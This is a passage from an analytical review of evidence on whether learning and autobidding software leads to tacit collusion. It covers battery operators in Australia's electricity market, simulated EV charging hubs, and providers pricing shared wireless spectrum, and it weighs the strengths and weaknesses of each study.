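A battery earns money from the gap between its buying and selling prices, and each extra megawatt-hour it moves narrows that gap by raising the buying price and lowering the selling price. Balakin and Roger (2025), in *Storage games*, analyse a market with two storage operators and conclude that this effect gives them strong incentives to collude tacitly by limiting the energy they move. The two-seller market represents the same problem if the gap is 1 minus the total energy the two batteries move and storage has no other costs, because the batteries' profits then equal those of the two sellers.

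Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few simple agents that operated batteries and learned only from past market prices and their own profits. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin call this "seeming collusion" because imperfect exploration could explain it without any sophisticated strategy.

An observer could easily mistake poor learning for mutual restraint in *PowerMarketJax*, which simulated 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trading power with one another. A single household could gain about €1.13 a day by charging around midday and selling in the evening. The gain shrank as more households did the same and became a loss at around 210 to 240 households, so the best outcome required only some households to trade this way. When all the agents shared one neural network, they sold their initial stored energy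 and then left their batteries nearly empty, although the first household to resume trading would have profited.

Agents can also compete for the customers who use the power. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion in Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Price Competition*, Paudel and Das (2024) simulated two identical electric-vehicle charging hubs at a road intersection in Tampa, Florida. Each hub had 150 fast chargers and a battery, and bought power at wholesale prices it could not influence. Every hour it set a price between one and two times the lower of the day-ahead and real-time wholesale prices. Drivers went to the cheapest hub with an available charger, treating prices within 5% of each other as equal. If only the more expensive hub had room, some drivers left without charging.

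The hubs learned with SAC or DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Paudel and Das scored the results on the collusion index, with pricing at cost as the competitive benchmark. The median score ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 across six combinations of learning method and network design. Hubs using SAC charged more than hubs using DQN. In a variant where drivers never left because of the price, the score rose to about 0.6.

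Paudel and Das interpret these scores as low to moderate collusion, but the index cannot establish that. Two independent hubs with limited space have good reason to charge more than cost, because the more expensive hub still gets some drivers when the cheaper one fills up. The agents could see wholesale prices, the total number of drivers seeking a charge and the state of their own batteries, but they had no direct record of each other's prices. A hub could therefore hardly have recognised a price cut by its rival, let alone punished it. Paudel and Das did not test for punishment.

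### Why the results differ

The three most detailed studies use the same competitive benchmark but differ in most other respects.

| Study | Sellers | Line limits | Learning method | Competitive benchmark | Likely cause of high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | 4 | In half of the 18 markets | TD3 | Bids at cost | Market power, with signs of collusion in two of the three markets tested |
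| Pan and colleagues, British day-ahead market | 66 | Yes | PPO and SAC | Bids at cost | Market power |
| Paudel and Das | 2 | No, but each hub has limited chargers | SAC and DQN | Prices at cost | Unclear, with no test for punishment |

The number of sellers probably accounts for some of the difference. In the pricing model of Ivaldi and colleagues, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.75 with four sellers and about 0.985 with 66. The agents of Pan and colleagues had a discount factor of 0.99, just above the threshold for 66 sellers. But 66 agents would also have to find a joint strategy by experimenting independently, and the model doesn't account for that difficulty.

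The information available to the agents may matter more. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents kept a record of recent prices across the network, so they could detect a deviation and respond to it. In the British day-ahead market, an agent saw the demand forecast and the state of its own plant, but no past prices. Agents with so little information can exercise market power or fail to learn their best bids, but they can hardly sustain collusion through threats. The British result is therefore weak evidence that large markets are safe from collusion, because it does not show what 66 agents with a memory of prices would learn.

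Line limits also make the results harder to interpret. They raised markups sharply in the four-generator market, and both sets of agents that showed signs of collusion were bidding on a constrained network. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not run their three tests on the markets without line limits, which would have been a useful comparison because no single generator was indispensable there and market power was weaker.

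The learning method alone can change the result. In the British real-time market, the same generators under the same rules learned to bid between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost, depending on the algorithm. A high or low price from one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to what another would produce.

All three studies use cost as their baseline, so their headline figures may also include ordinary market power. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, test whether agents have reached a Nash equilibrium by freezing the strategies of all but one generator and training a new agent to earn as much as possible against them. On a 39-location network, the new agent's improvement averaged about 0.2% and never exceeded 1.3%. Such small gains make incomplete learning an unlikely cause of high prices, but they cannot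 rule out collusion sustained by threats, since deviating from such collusion would also be unprofitable. According to Xu and colleagues, most power market simulations rely on training curves levelling off and do not measure distance from equilibrium.

Researchers can also influence the outcome by choosing how agents train. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified Italian electricity system and searched extensively for settings under which independent learners produced results consistent with competition. This makes sense in a study of long-term energy policy, where collusion would obscure the policies' effects. But competitive prices in such a model are poor evidence of how commercial bidding software would behave, because a company tuning its own agents would look for the settings that earned the most profit.

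## Has it happened in a real power grid?

Eschenbaum found that some commercial batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market hold back power in the evening, as if their operators took account of the profits of rival companies that use the same bidding software. This is the most direct evidence so far that bidding software weakens competition in a working grid. Because these batteries share a software provider, the cause may differ from that of the collusion that separately trained agents learn in simulations.

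### Who bids for the batteries

Autobidders differ in how much of a bid they prepare, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*. The owner can limit how heavily the software uses the battery and how much risk it takes. Once the day's prices are final, every change to the megawatts on offer must come with a specific reason that the authorities can verify. A battery withholds power by offering it above the price at which the market is likely to clear.

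No public register shows which software a battery uses, so Eschenbaum used company filings, product pages and owners' statements to match 42 of the 52 batteries in the study to 11 providers. The data cover every five-minute interval from April 2025 to February 2026. Tesla's Autobidder served 14 of the batteries and Fluence's Mosaic served ten, and together they accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.6 GW of matched capacity. Fluence had 63% of the matched capacity in New South Wales, while Tesla had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria. In South Australia no provider had more than 29%.

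These matches are a weak point in the study. The evidence for half of the batteries assigned to Tesla is indirect, such as the owner having bought Tesla hardware that usually comes with Tesla's software. Modo Energy's *Australia*, published in early 2025, reported that most of the country's battery capacity was optimised by owners themselves or by companies that pay for the right to trade a battery. An owner can run Tesla's or Fluence's software and still make many of its own trading decisions, so a provider's share of capacity may overstate its influence over bids.

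### Why bids that move together prove little

Suppose two battery owners rely on the same forecast, which predicts a shortage at 7 pm. Energy kept until then will earn more, so both owners raise their offer prices at 5 pm. Each profits from doing this whatever the other does. Their prices rise together, but neither owner has given up profit to benefit the other.

Eschenbaum measured how closely the bids of each pair of batteries moved together during a day. The timing of bid changes showed the clearest sign of shared software. From July 2025, the average correlation in timing was 0.35 for pairs with the same provider in the same region, 0.25 for pairs with the same provider in different regions, and 0.04 for pairs with different providers in the same region. The providers' update routines affect when batteries change their bids, but these correlations do not show who profits from the changes.

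Shared forecasts can cost users money even when each owner bids only in their own interest. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, moving more batteries to one provider leaves the average price unchanged but makes the price follow scarcity more closely, so users pay more when they need the most power. In the Australian data, batteries on the same software bid more alike in regions where fewer providers dominated, but four regions are too few to separate the effect of provider concentration from other differences between them.

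### What happened when stored energy became public

Until July 2025, companies could see their rivals' past bids and output but had to guess how much energy the rivals' batteries held. The market operator then began to publish how much energy batteries had held the previous day, along with totals for each region.

Batteries seem to have used their energy better after the reform. Eschenbaum tried small changes to a sample of bids and counted how often at least one change would have earned the owner more than A$1 extra in a five-minute interval. For changes within the energy market, the share fell from 21.7% to 8.8%. The share with more than A$100 to gain fell from 13.0% to 0.9%. In the early evening, high-priced offers also rose more when a region's batteries were low and fell more when they were full, which helps save energy for when the grid needs it most.

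The reform also widened the gap in bid correlation between batteries that shared both a provider and a region and those that shared only a provider. For the general level of discharge offers, the gap grew by 0.045, mainly because the correlation fell among batteries that shared only a provider. Among those that shared both, it barely moved, from 0.369 to 0.371. The timing of bid changes is stronger evidence, since the correlation among batteries that shared both rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

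This comparison covers three months before the reform and eight months after it, so seasonal conditions or software updates could explain part of the change. Because Eschenbaum also pooled the two periods when testing for restraint, the study does not show whether disclosure led batteries to hold back, as Possnig's theory suggests richer public information sometimes could.

### The conduct test

To tell restraint from a shared response to information, Eschenbaum looked for missed sales that would have raised the battery owners' profits. The test covered 12 Tesla and seven Fluence batteries between 4 pm and 10 pm. It used intervals in which a battery was close to setting the price, had spare capacity on offer just above that price, and ran the same software as a nearby battery owned by another company.

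A battery that sells a megawatt-hour now cannot sell it later, so the test first needs a value for stored energy. Eschenbaum estimated it for each battery from the previous 90 days of market data. The calculation starts at 10 pm with a value for whatever energy is left, then works back through the day in five-minute steps. At each step the battery makes the choice with the highest total:

value of stored energy now = profit in this interval + expected value of the energy left afterwards

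In the late afternoon and evening, the median value of another megawatt-hour ranged from A$38 to A$163. It was lowest when the battery and the region's batteries as a whole were well charged, and highest when the battery was low and the region's batteries were moderately charged.

Eschenbaum then lowered the bid price of 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant capacity to the clearing price and reran the interval on a copy of the market's dispatch program, leaving every other bid unchanged. When the copy was tested with the original bids, half of its prices were within A$0.05 of the official ones.

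Each rerun gives the change in profit for the battery's owner, including any other batteries it has in the region, and for other companies' batteries on the same software. The other companies' profit usually falls because the extra supply lowers the price. The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that those companies' profits appear to have in a battery's bids. When λ is 0, only the owner's profit counts, and when it is 1, a dollar earned by a rival on the same software counts as much as a dollar earned by the owner.

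An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Batteries A and B use the same software but have different owners. In one interval, A sells 5 MWh and B sells 20 MWh, both at A$200 per MWh. A could sell one more MWh, which would lower the price to A$195. Keeping that energy for later is worth A$120, so A would make A$75 on the extra sale but lose A$5 on each of its other five MWh, for a net gain of A$50. B would lose A$100 on its 20 MWh.

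If A's bids serve only its owner, A should make the sale. Holding back makes sense at any λ of 0.5 or more. At a λ of 1, for example, the sale counts as a loss of A$50.

With real bids, Eschenbaum tried different values of λ and measured how much forgone profit each one left unexplained:

*Q*(λ) = average of [max(owner's gain + λ × change in the other companies' profit, 0)]²

In the example, the term in square brackets is A$50 when λ is 0, A$25 when λ is 0.25, and zero when λ is 0.5 or more. The estimate is the λ that makes *Q* smallest. The drop in *Q* from its value at λ = 0 shows how much better the bids make sense if bidders give weight to rivals that use the same software.

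### Restraint grows with the provider's share

Eschenbaum ran the test separately for each provider and grouped the results by the provider's share of near-margin battery capacity. Battery capacity is near-margin if it is offered within one price band of the clearing price.

| Provider's share of near-margin capacity | Tesla: λ | Tesla: fall in *Q* | Fluence: λ | Fluence: fall in *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
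| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

The estimates of λ near 1 mean little without the fall in *Q*. Every change in the test adds supply, which usually hurts rivals, so a higher λ can nearly always explain more restraint, and the estimate tends to rise to its limit. When Eschenbaum randomly shuffled the rivals' losses among the tested Tesla bids, the estimate still tended to be 1. But *Q* rarely fell by more than about 5% in the shuffled data, compared with 14% to 28% in the real data for shares between 30% and 70%.

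Above 70%, too few intervals involve more than one owner to give a reliable result. Below 30%, counting rivals hardly improves the fit. Eschenbaum interprets this as a real threshold, arguing that the sample was large enough to detect restraint at lower shares if it existed.

The threshold may instead reflect how much profit rivals could lose. If B in the example sold only 2 MWh, it would lose A$10 from A's extra sale, and A should make the sale even at a λ of 1. Software that fully counted every client's profit would therefore show little restraint where it had few clients. Eschenbaum uses similar reasoning to explain why the test found nothing in the markets for frequency services, where the changes barely affected rivals' profits. A provider with less than 30% is therefore not necessarily safe, and the threshold could differ in a market with larger batteries or more sensitive prices.

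In Queensland and Victoria, which supplied most of the informative intervals, battery capacity was more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner, so the pattern would not be visible in ownership records.

### Could something else explain the restraint?

Any battery selling power loses money when the price falls, whatever software it uses. Eschenbaum therefore replaced the rivals on the same software with groups of nearby batteries that had different owners and providers but a similar number of batteries and similar capacity. For both providers, none of the 500 substitute groups improved the fit as much as the real group.

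This is the best evidence that the software itself matters, though it is stronger for Fluence than for Tesla. The real Fluence group reduced *Q* by 9.7%, compared with an average of 2.1% for the substitutes. For Tesla, the figures were 19.6% and 13.2%, so about two-thirds of the reduction would appear even with rivals that shared no software.

The test also uses the actual price, which nobody knew when the software submitted its bid, so a reasonable bid could look too cautious in hindsight. If that explained the result, the effect should be strongest among bids fixed long before the interval, because they relied on the oldest forecasts. Eschenbaum found that it was strongest among the most recently changed bids. For Tesla, *Q* fell by 19.8% among bids last changed within 15 minutes of the interval, by 2.6% among those changed 15 to 60 minutes before, and not at all among older ones. Fluence's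 results followed the same order, although few bids in either group were more than an hour old.

An unobserved private cost might also have made the extra sales unattractive. For example, a battery's warranty could limit its use, or its owner might have expected a higher future price than the study assumed. Eschenbaum calculated how large such a cost would have to be to explain the restraint just as well as the shared software does. For Fluence, it ranged from A$8 to A$28 per megawatt-hour. Eschenbaum compares these figures with A$11, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy when the calculation used a finer or coarser numerical grid.

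That comparison favors the study too much, because changing the grid reflects only errors in the arithmetic. An owner's forecast could easily differ from Eschenbaum's by A$15 on an evening when stored energy is worth more than A$100, so private costs remain a plausible explanation for much of the Fluence result.

For Tesla, a cost of A$16 per megawatt-hour could explain one of the four groups between 30% and 70%, and A$59 could explain another, but no cost per megawatt-hour could explain the other two. Eschenbaum considers those two decisive. But no cost was large enough because some of the forgone profit came from changes that did not make the battery sell more power. This is puzzling in a test for withheld sales and makes the Tesla result harder to interpret.

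Counting rivals on the same software reduced *Q* by at most 28%, so even the best fit leaves most of the forgone profit unexplained. Poor forecasts, cautious owners and errors in the estimated storage values probably account for much of the rest.

### What it costs users

Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year, or roughly US$3.8 million at the exchange rate in MacroBusiness' *Batteries rise to fight gas cartel* (2026). Tesla's batteries account for A$3.1 million of this and Fluence's for A$2.4 million. The total is well under 0.1% of the market's wholesale power spending.

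Eschenbaum reached this figure by finding the most profitable extra sale for each restrained battery and multiplying the resulting fall in price by the region's demand. The median fall was A$1.28 per megawatt-hour and the largest was about A$59. In a region using 6,000 MW, paying A$1.28 more per megawatt-hour costs users A$640 over five minutes.

Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time, while several batteries competing harder would lower the price further. But the method also biases the estimate upward in two ways, so the true cost could be higher or lower. It counts the lower price when a battery sells more but leaves out the higher price later, when that battery has less energy left to sell. And where several batteries could have sold more in the same interval, it uses the one whose sale would have lowered the price most.

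The batteries themselves gained very little. Eschenbaum separately examined the sampled intervals in which an extra sale would have been profitable for a battery's owner, but unprofitable once rivals' losses were counted. The owners who held back gave up about A$29,000 in total, and other owners' batteries on the same software avoided losing about A$54,000. With so little at stake, the restraint looks more like a by-product of shared software than a deliberate scheme.

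The battery fleet has grown quickly since the study's data ended. Nexithon Technologies' *Australia's Batteries Won the Peak. The Spread Is the Scoreboard* (2026) cites market operator figures showing that batteries set the price in almost half of intervals in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. The same restraint could now affect many more intervals. But the gap between the prices at which batteries buy and sell fell from A$123 to A$59 per megawatt-hour over the same year, which leaves less profit to protect.

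Batteries have probably saved users far more than this restraint costs them. MacroBusiness reports that the average wholesale price in the second quarter of 2026 was A$74 per megawatt-hour, 47% lower than a year earlier. *Significant shift* (Vorrath, 2026) describes a report that attributes the lower prices to a near tripling of battery capacity and more diverse ownership of wind and solar farms.

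### Is this tacit collusion?

The study is stronger evidence that one provider's software serves its clients as a group than that rivals independently learned restraint. In the simulations, each seller's agent adjusts to the others and may learn that undercutting provokes retaliation. In Eschenbaum's study, the batteries that show restraint share a provider, and Eschenbaum did not test whether they punish a battery that sells more.

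Retaliation could still play a part, because the test holds all other bids fixed, while real autobidders can respond within minutes. An owner that expected rivals to answer extra sales with lower offers would have its own reason to hold back. But that concern should apply to rivals on any software, so retaliation does not easily explain why the real groups fit better than the substitutes.

A provider might also have a financial reason to benefit its clients as a group. Eschenbaum notes that Tesla typically takes a share of the revenue from batteries that use its software. A company paid this way earns more when its clients' combined revenue rises, even if one of them loses a profitable sale. The study contains no direct evidence that Tesla designed its software to benefit its clients as a group.

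Restraint could also arise without any such design. Suppose the software estimates how much the price falls when a battery sells more. If batteries on the same software tend to sell at the same time, it will attribute to one battery a price fall that several caused together. It will then overestimate each battery's effect on the price and hold back too much. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Australian software, but it resembles a problem Douglas and colleagues found in identical learners, which never get data on what happens when only one of them changes its price.

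The result rests on one working paper covering 19 batteries and two providers. Another team could check much of it, since the bids, prices and dispatch data are public. Confirming the cause would require the providers' code or internal records, or a natural experiment in which a battery changed provider but kept its owner and location. Eschenbaum could not observe such changes.

### What the providers and the regulator say

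In submissions to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) in March 2026, Tesla and Fluence denied that their software coordinates bids. Both companies wrote before Eschenbaum's study appeared, so they addressed the general concern and not the study's evidence. Neither company appears to have published a reply to the study.

Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, then optimises bids within limits set by the owner, the market rules and the battery's hardware. The company considers reinforcement learning impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably stay within physical limits. It also keeps each client's battery separate, so the software for one battery has no information about the others.

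If this description is accurate, Mosaic is unlikely to learn to collude through trial and error, as the agents in the simulations do. The pattern that Eschenbaum found could still occur, because separate batteries can use similar forecasts or similar assumptions about how their sales affect the price. Fluence lists the assumed price sensitivity among the settings that can differ between batteries. Errors in that setting could lead batteries to hold back too much, even if each one operates without information about the others.

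The two accounts also disagree about who controls the bids. Eschenbaum argues that bids are too complex for owners to override often. Fluence counters that traders are on duty at all hours, choose the prices and often add their own limits during the day. It cites several days of very high prices in June 2025, when human traders visibly steered many batteries. Eschenbaum excluded four June days with extreme prices, so those days cannot explain the result. If traders also control most ordinary bids, the software is a less likely cause, but it is harder to explain why the restraint varies with the choice of provider.

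Tesla (2026) likewise describes Autobidder as following its owners' strategies, and adds that it cannot coordinate with other batteries without explicit human input. Tesla offered to show regulators how the software works internally. This could help settle the matter if it covered how the software forecasts prices and estimates the effect of each battery's sales. Neither submission includes data on how batteries with the same software bid.

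The regulator has since responded to the spread of autobidders, though mainly to improve compliance with existing bidding rules. In August 2026 it published a bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (AER, 2026), which suggests what records owners should keep to explain automated changes to their bids. These suggestions are not binding. The bulletin also covers checks for owners to make before hiring an outside provider. AER says the software has many benefits but warns that using it without proper safeguards can increase the risk of breaking market rules.

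### Petrol stations and rental housing

Studies of two other industries have linked pricing software to weaker competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, and used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer when each station had adopted the software. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is closer to the simulations than the Australian result is, because the gains depended on rivals also using software. But the researchers could not see the programs, so they could not tell whether rivals shared a provider or how the programs kept margins high.

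*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied American apartment buildings whose managers used the same pricing software. It found that rents fitted a model in which the software took competitors' profits into account. Eschenbaum adapted this approach to batteries. The rental study had to estimate how tenants would respond to different rents, whereas Eschenbaum could change a bid and calculate the new price from the market's rules. However, the battery study still depends on an estimate of what stored energy would have earned later.

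## Do agents that sell service over shared radio spectrum collude?

Agents that set prices for wireless service on a shared band sometimes learn to charge more than they would under competition. There is much less evidence of this than for electricity, and most of it comes from two short simulation papers by Zai and Berry. Some of the prices that look collusive may be ordinary equilibrium prices. When the band is congested, higher prices can raise total welfare while leaving customers worse off.

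### How providers compete on a shared band

A mobile operator usually holds licences that give it sole use of certain frequencies. Firms paid more than $19 billion for 1,090 licences in a single US auction in 2008 (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2015, *The Cost of Free Spectrum*). On an unlicensed band, such as those that carry Wi-Fi, any provider that follows the technical rules can offer service. Newcomers can enter cheaply, but providers' signals interfere with one another, so each extra customer slows service for everyone on the band, including rivals' customers.

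Economists model this by assuming that customers weigh price and delay together and choose the provider with the lowest delivered price:

delivered price = price charged + (customers on the band / bandwidth)

On a shared band, the number of customers includes those of every provider. On a licensed band, it includes only the licence holder's own.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that competition drives the price on a shared band to zero if serving a customer costs nothing. If several providers charge the same positive price, one of them can attract every customer on the band by cutting its price slightly, because all the customers suffer the same delay. It loses almost nothing on each existing customer and gains all of its rivals' customers. The cut is profitable even for a provider that also has a licensed band and loses a few customers from it.

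A price of zero on the shared band leads to overcrowding, and a licensed operator can make it worse by raising its own price, which pushes customers onto that band. In one version of the model, Nguyen and colleagues find that opening new unlicensed spectrum can reduce total welfare by as much as 62%.

### What the agents learned

Zai and Berry simulated an incumbent with a licensed band and several entrants that shared another band. Each provider was a separate DQN agent that chose one of ten prices, or one of ten quantities of customers to serve, in every round and then observed its revenue. It remembered recent rounds but had no information about how demand depends on price. In the main experiments, two entrants shared a band half as wide as the incumbent's. Each result is an average of six runs, so a rare outcome would be easy to miss.

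Prices in the model run from 0 to 1, the most any customer would pay. The competitive benchmark for providers that compete on price is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, in which the incumbent charges 0.25 and the entrants charge nothing. In the collusive benchmark, all the providers charge 0.5.

When the agents had no memory, the entrants' prices fell to the lowest level available. Prices were higher when the agents could see past rounds, and rose further with longer memory. The incumbent stayed near its Nash price, so the entrants accounted for most of the departure from competition. When the agents chose quantities instead of prices, the entrants also stayed close to the Nash equilibrium.

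Zai and Berry give exact figures for a simpler case with two sellers, no congestion, and the same demand as the two-seller market described earlier.

| Choice and measure | Learned by the two sellers | Nash | Collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers set prices: price | 0.233 and 0.249 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Sellers set prices: customers served by each | 0.416 and 0.424 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Sellers set prices: revenue of each | 0.067 and 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
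| Sellers set quantities: price | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Sellers set quantities: customers served by each | 0.335 and 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Sellers set quantities: revenue of each | 0.108 and 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The sellers that set prices earned about half of the collusive revenue, giving a collusion index of 0.52. Those that set quantities ended up almost exactly at the Nash price.

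Customers nevertheless did better with the sellers that scored higher on the index. They paid about 0.155 on average (revenue divided by customers served), roughly half of what customers paid in the quantity game. This was less than the average posted price because everyone went to the cheaper seller whenever the two prices differed. The two games' scores are not comparable, because the competitive benchmark is much harsher for sellers that compete on price.

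### Why choosing quantities makes a difference

Zai and Berry attribute the result for quantities to the structure of the game. It is a potential game, which means that a single number rises whenever any seller increases its own profit by changing its quantity. Sellers that keep making such changes one at a time cannot return to an earlier set of quantities, so they end up at a Nash equilibrium, which is not guaranteed when they compete on price.

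The size of the gain from collusion probably matters too. When sellers set quantities, moving from the Nash equilibrium to full collusion raises each seller's profit from 0.111 to 0.125. When they set prices, the same move raises it from zero to 0.125, and almost any positive price that both charge improves on the equilibrium. Learning agents are more likely to detect the larger gain.

Possnig showed that agents choosing quantities can learn to collude if they observe the right kind of signal. The potential-game argument does not rule this out, because it applies to sellers that pursue immediate profit.

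Whether price or quantity competition is the more realistic model depends on the band. *The Value of Sharing Intermittent Spectrum* (Berry, Honig and colleagues, 2017) analyses the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, 100 MHz of American spectrum that commercial providers share with naval radar. When the radar is active, providers have to move their customers onto their own licensed bands. These extra customers may slow the licensed service, so each provider limits how many it takes on, and the price on the shared band usually stays above zero. Berry and colleagues therefore model the providers as choosing quantities. They consider price competition a better fit for a band where traffic can always stay.

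This suggests that learned price collusion is more of a concern on ordinary unlicensed bands than on bands that providers must sometimes vacate. Zai and Berry's simulations do not test this directly, because their shared band is always available.

### Are the higher prices really collusive?

The short list of prices makes some of these results hard to interpret. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) removed the incumbent, set the shared band's bandwidth to 1, and let the agents choose among ten prices from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.10.

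With price steps this large, undercutting can be unprofitable even if nobody retaliates. If two sellers both charge 0.15, each earns 0.032, while a seller that cuts its price to 0.05 gets all the customers but earns only 0.024. Both sellers charging 0.15 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is both charging 0.05. Pairs of agents without memory settled at 0.15, and so did a pair that remembered two rounds. Zai and Berry call this a mild form of coordination and distinguish it from tacit collusion, because neither seller gives up immediate profit.

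With three sellers, each would earn only 0.021 at a price of 0.15, so a seller can earn more by undercutting the others. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to charge the lowest price, and the three agents learned to do so.

The same problem may affect the figures for the market without congestion. If those agents chose from the same ten prices, 0.15 would be a Nash equilibrium there too, with each seller serving 0.425 customers and earning 0.064. The agents served about 0.42 and earned about 0.065. Measured from this equilibrium instead of a price of zero, their collusion index would fall from 0.52 to about 0.02. Their average posted price of 0.24 was higher than 0.15, but they earned almost no extra revenue from it.

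The evidence of restraint is better in the congested market. Pairs of agents with longer memories sometimes reached prices above 0.15, though still well below the collusive benchmark. In one experiment where exploration ended sooner, both agents charged about 0.35. At that price, each earned 0.057 and could have earned 0.094 by cutting its price to 0.25.

The agents may not have known this. In that experiment the exploration rate shrank by 10% a round instead of 1%. If it started at 100%, it would fall below 1% after 44 rounds instead of 459. Two sellers with ten prices and a two-round memory can face 10,000 different histories, so the agents had little chance to find out how well undercutting worked after each one. Chica and colleagues showed that Q-learners can lock in a high price if they have not discovered how well undercutting works by the time exploration ends.

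Neither of Zai and Berry's papers reports a test in which a seller is forced to undercut. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) includes one for sellers with a limited stock and a deadline, such as airlines selling seats. Wireless capacity is similar in that capacity left unused in one hour cannot be sold later. Independent DQN agents consistently learned to collude in this market, as did PPO agents, and prices quickly returned to the collusive level after a forced deviation. This shows that the high prices can survive a disturbance, but it is weaker evidence that the agents punish undercutting, because agents that charged a high price only out of habit would also return to it.

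### When collusion raises total welfare

Zai and Berry measure the effect of collusion on customers and providers together with a ratio:

price of collusion = total welfare at the Nash equilibrium / total welfare under collusion

Total welfare is the value of the service to the customers who receive it, minus the cost of delay. Payments are not counted because they only move money from customers to providers. If the ratio of competitive welfare to the agents' welfare is above 1, collusion reduces total welfare. In an experiment with two entrants and no incumbent, the ratio was about 0.886, so welfare was about 13% higher than at the competitive benchmark.

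A calculation that does not appear in either paper shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that the band has a bandwidth of 1 and all providers charge the same price, *p*. If they serve *X* customers in total, the delay costs each customer *X*, and the last customer to join is willing to pay a delivered price of 1 − *X*. Customers keep joining until

*p* + *X* = 1 − *X*, which gives *X* = (1 − *p*)/2

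The service is worth *X* − *X*²/2 to these customers altogether. Delay costs them *X*², because *X* customers each lose *X*. Subtracting one from the other gives

total welfare = *X* − 3*X*²/2

Customers' surplus is the part of total welfare left after they have paid the providers.

| Price | Customers served | Providers' revenue | Customers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
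| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.154 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.125 |

Total welfare is highest at a price of 1/3, where the price equals the harm one more customer would do by delaying the 1/3 already on the band. At lower prices, some people join even though the service is worth less to them than the delay they cause. Higher prices turn away people who would value the service more than the delay they would cause, and above 2/3 total welfare is lower than if the service were free. Providers have no reason to charge that much, because their combined revenue peaks at a price of 1/2.

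Customers lose each time the price rises, because the faster service makes up for only part of what they pay. Their surplus falls by more than half as the price goes from 0 to 1/3. The providers take the whole improvement in welfare and some of the customers' surplus. A regulator could reduce crowding just as much by charging a fee for each customer on the band, and could spend the money on the public's behalf.

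The figure of 0.886 matches the ratio in the table of total welfare at a price of 0.05 to total welfare at 0.15, so the agents had probably learned to charge 0.15, the price at which neither gains by undercutting. If so, the result shows that a higher price can relieve congestion, but it is not beneficial tacit collusion in the usual sense. Customers' surplus would be 20% lower at 0.15 than at 0.05.

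Collusion helps total welfare less when there is more bandwidth. In the same model, full collusion at a price of 1/2 produces more welfare than a price of zero only if the bandwidth is below 2. An incumbent also changes the result. With the bandwidths from Zai and Berry's main experiments, their formulas imply that total welfare is 0.258 both at the Nash equilibrium for price competition and under full collusion, but collusion reduces the customers' share of it from 0.195 to 0.070.

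These numbers depend on simple assumptions, including that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and that all customers mind delay equally. Nguyen and colleagues show that when some customers mind delay more than others, a licensed operator facing a new unlicensed band may suddenly raise its price to serve only the most sensitive ones. This crowds the shared band and can leave customers as a whole worse off than before it opened.

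### Other sellers of network capacity

Zai and Berry mention cloud computing as another market where providers compete for customers and heavy use slows the service. Their model might apply to cloud providers that share capacity. It fits less well where each company runs its own data centres, because one company's customers do not slow another company's service. Neither paper simulates a computing market.

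Learning agents already set prices for one kind of network service. *Multi-Agent Dynamic Pricing in a Blockchain Protocol Using Gaussian Bandits* (2022) describes a pricing tool for companies that answer data queries on a blockchain network, and reports that several of them adopted it. Each agent adjusts its price based on its revenue, without seeing its rivals' prices. It could not easily tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand, so retaliation is difficult. However, bandit learners can reach high prices without retaliating.

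In other studies, the agents trade spectrum among themselves or buy it from an operator. *BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) simulated wireless operators whose language-model agents buy and sell temporary rights to a band. The best of the three sales methods it compared, an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, captured up to 71% of the possible gains from trade. This figure measures how often spectrum goes to the operator that values it most, so an auction can score well even if bidders keep the price low. *Market Driven Multi-domain Network Service Orchestration in 5G Networks* (Dieye, Jaafar and colleagues, 2020) examined collusion directly, but its eight learning agents bought spectrum, and the researchers chose in advance which two would collude.

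## What happens when agents bid for a share of bandwidth or compute?

Agents that buy capacity collude by holding down their bids, at the operator's expense. Researchers have produced this outcome in simulations of bandwidth sharing and auctions, though often under conditions that favoured it. Nobody appears to have shown it for compute.

### How the Kelly mechanism divides capacity

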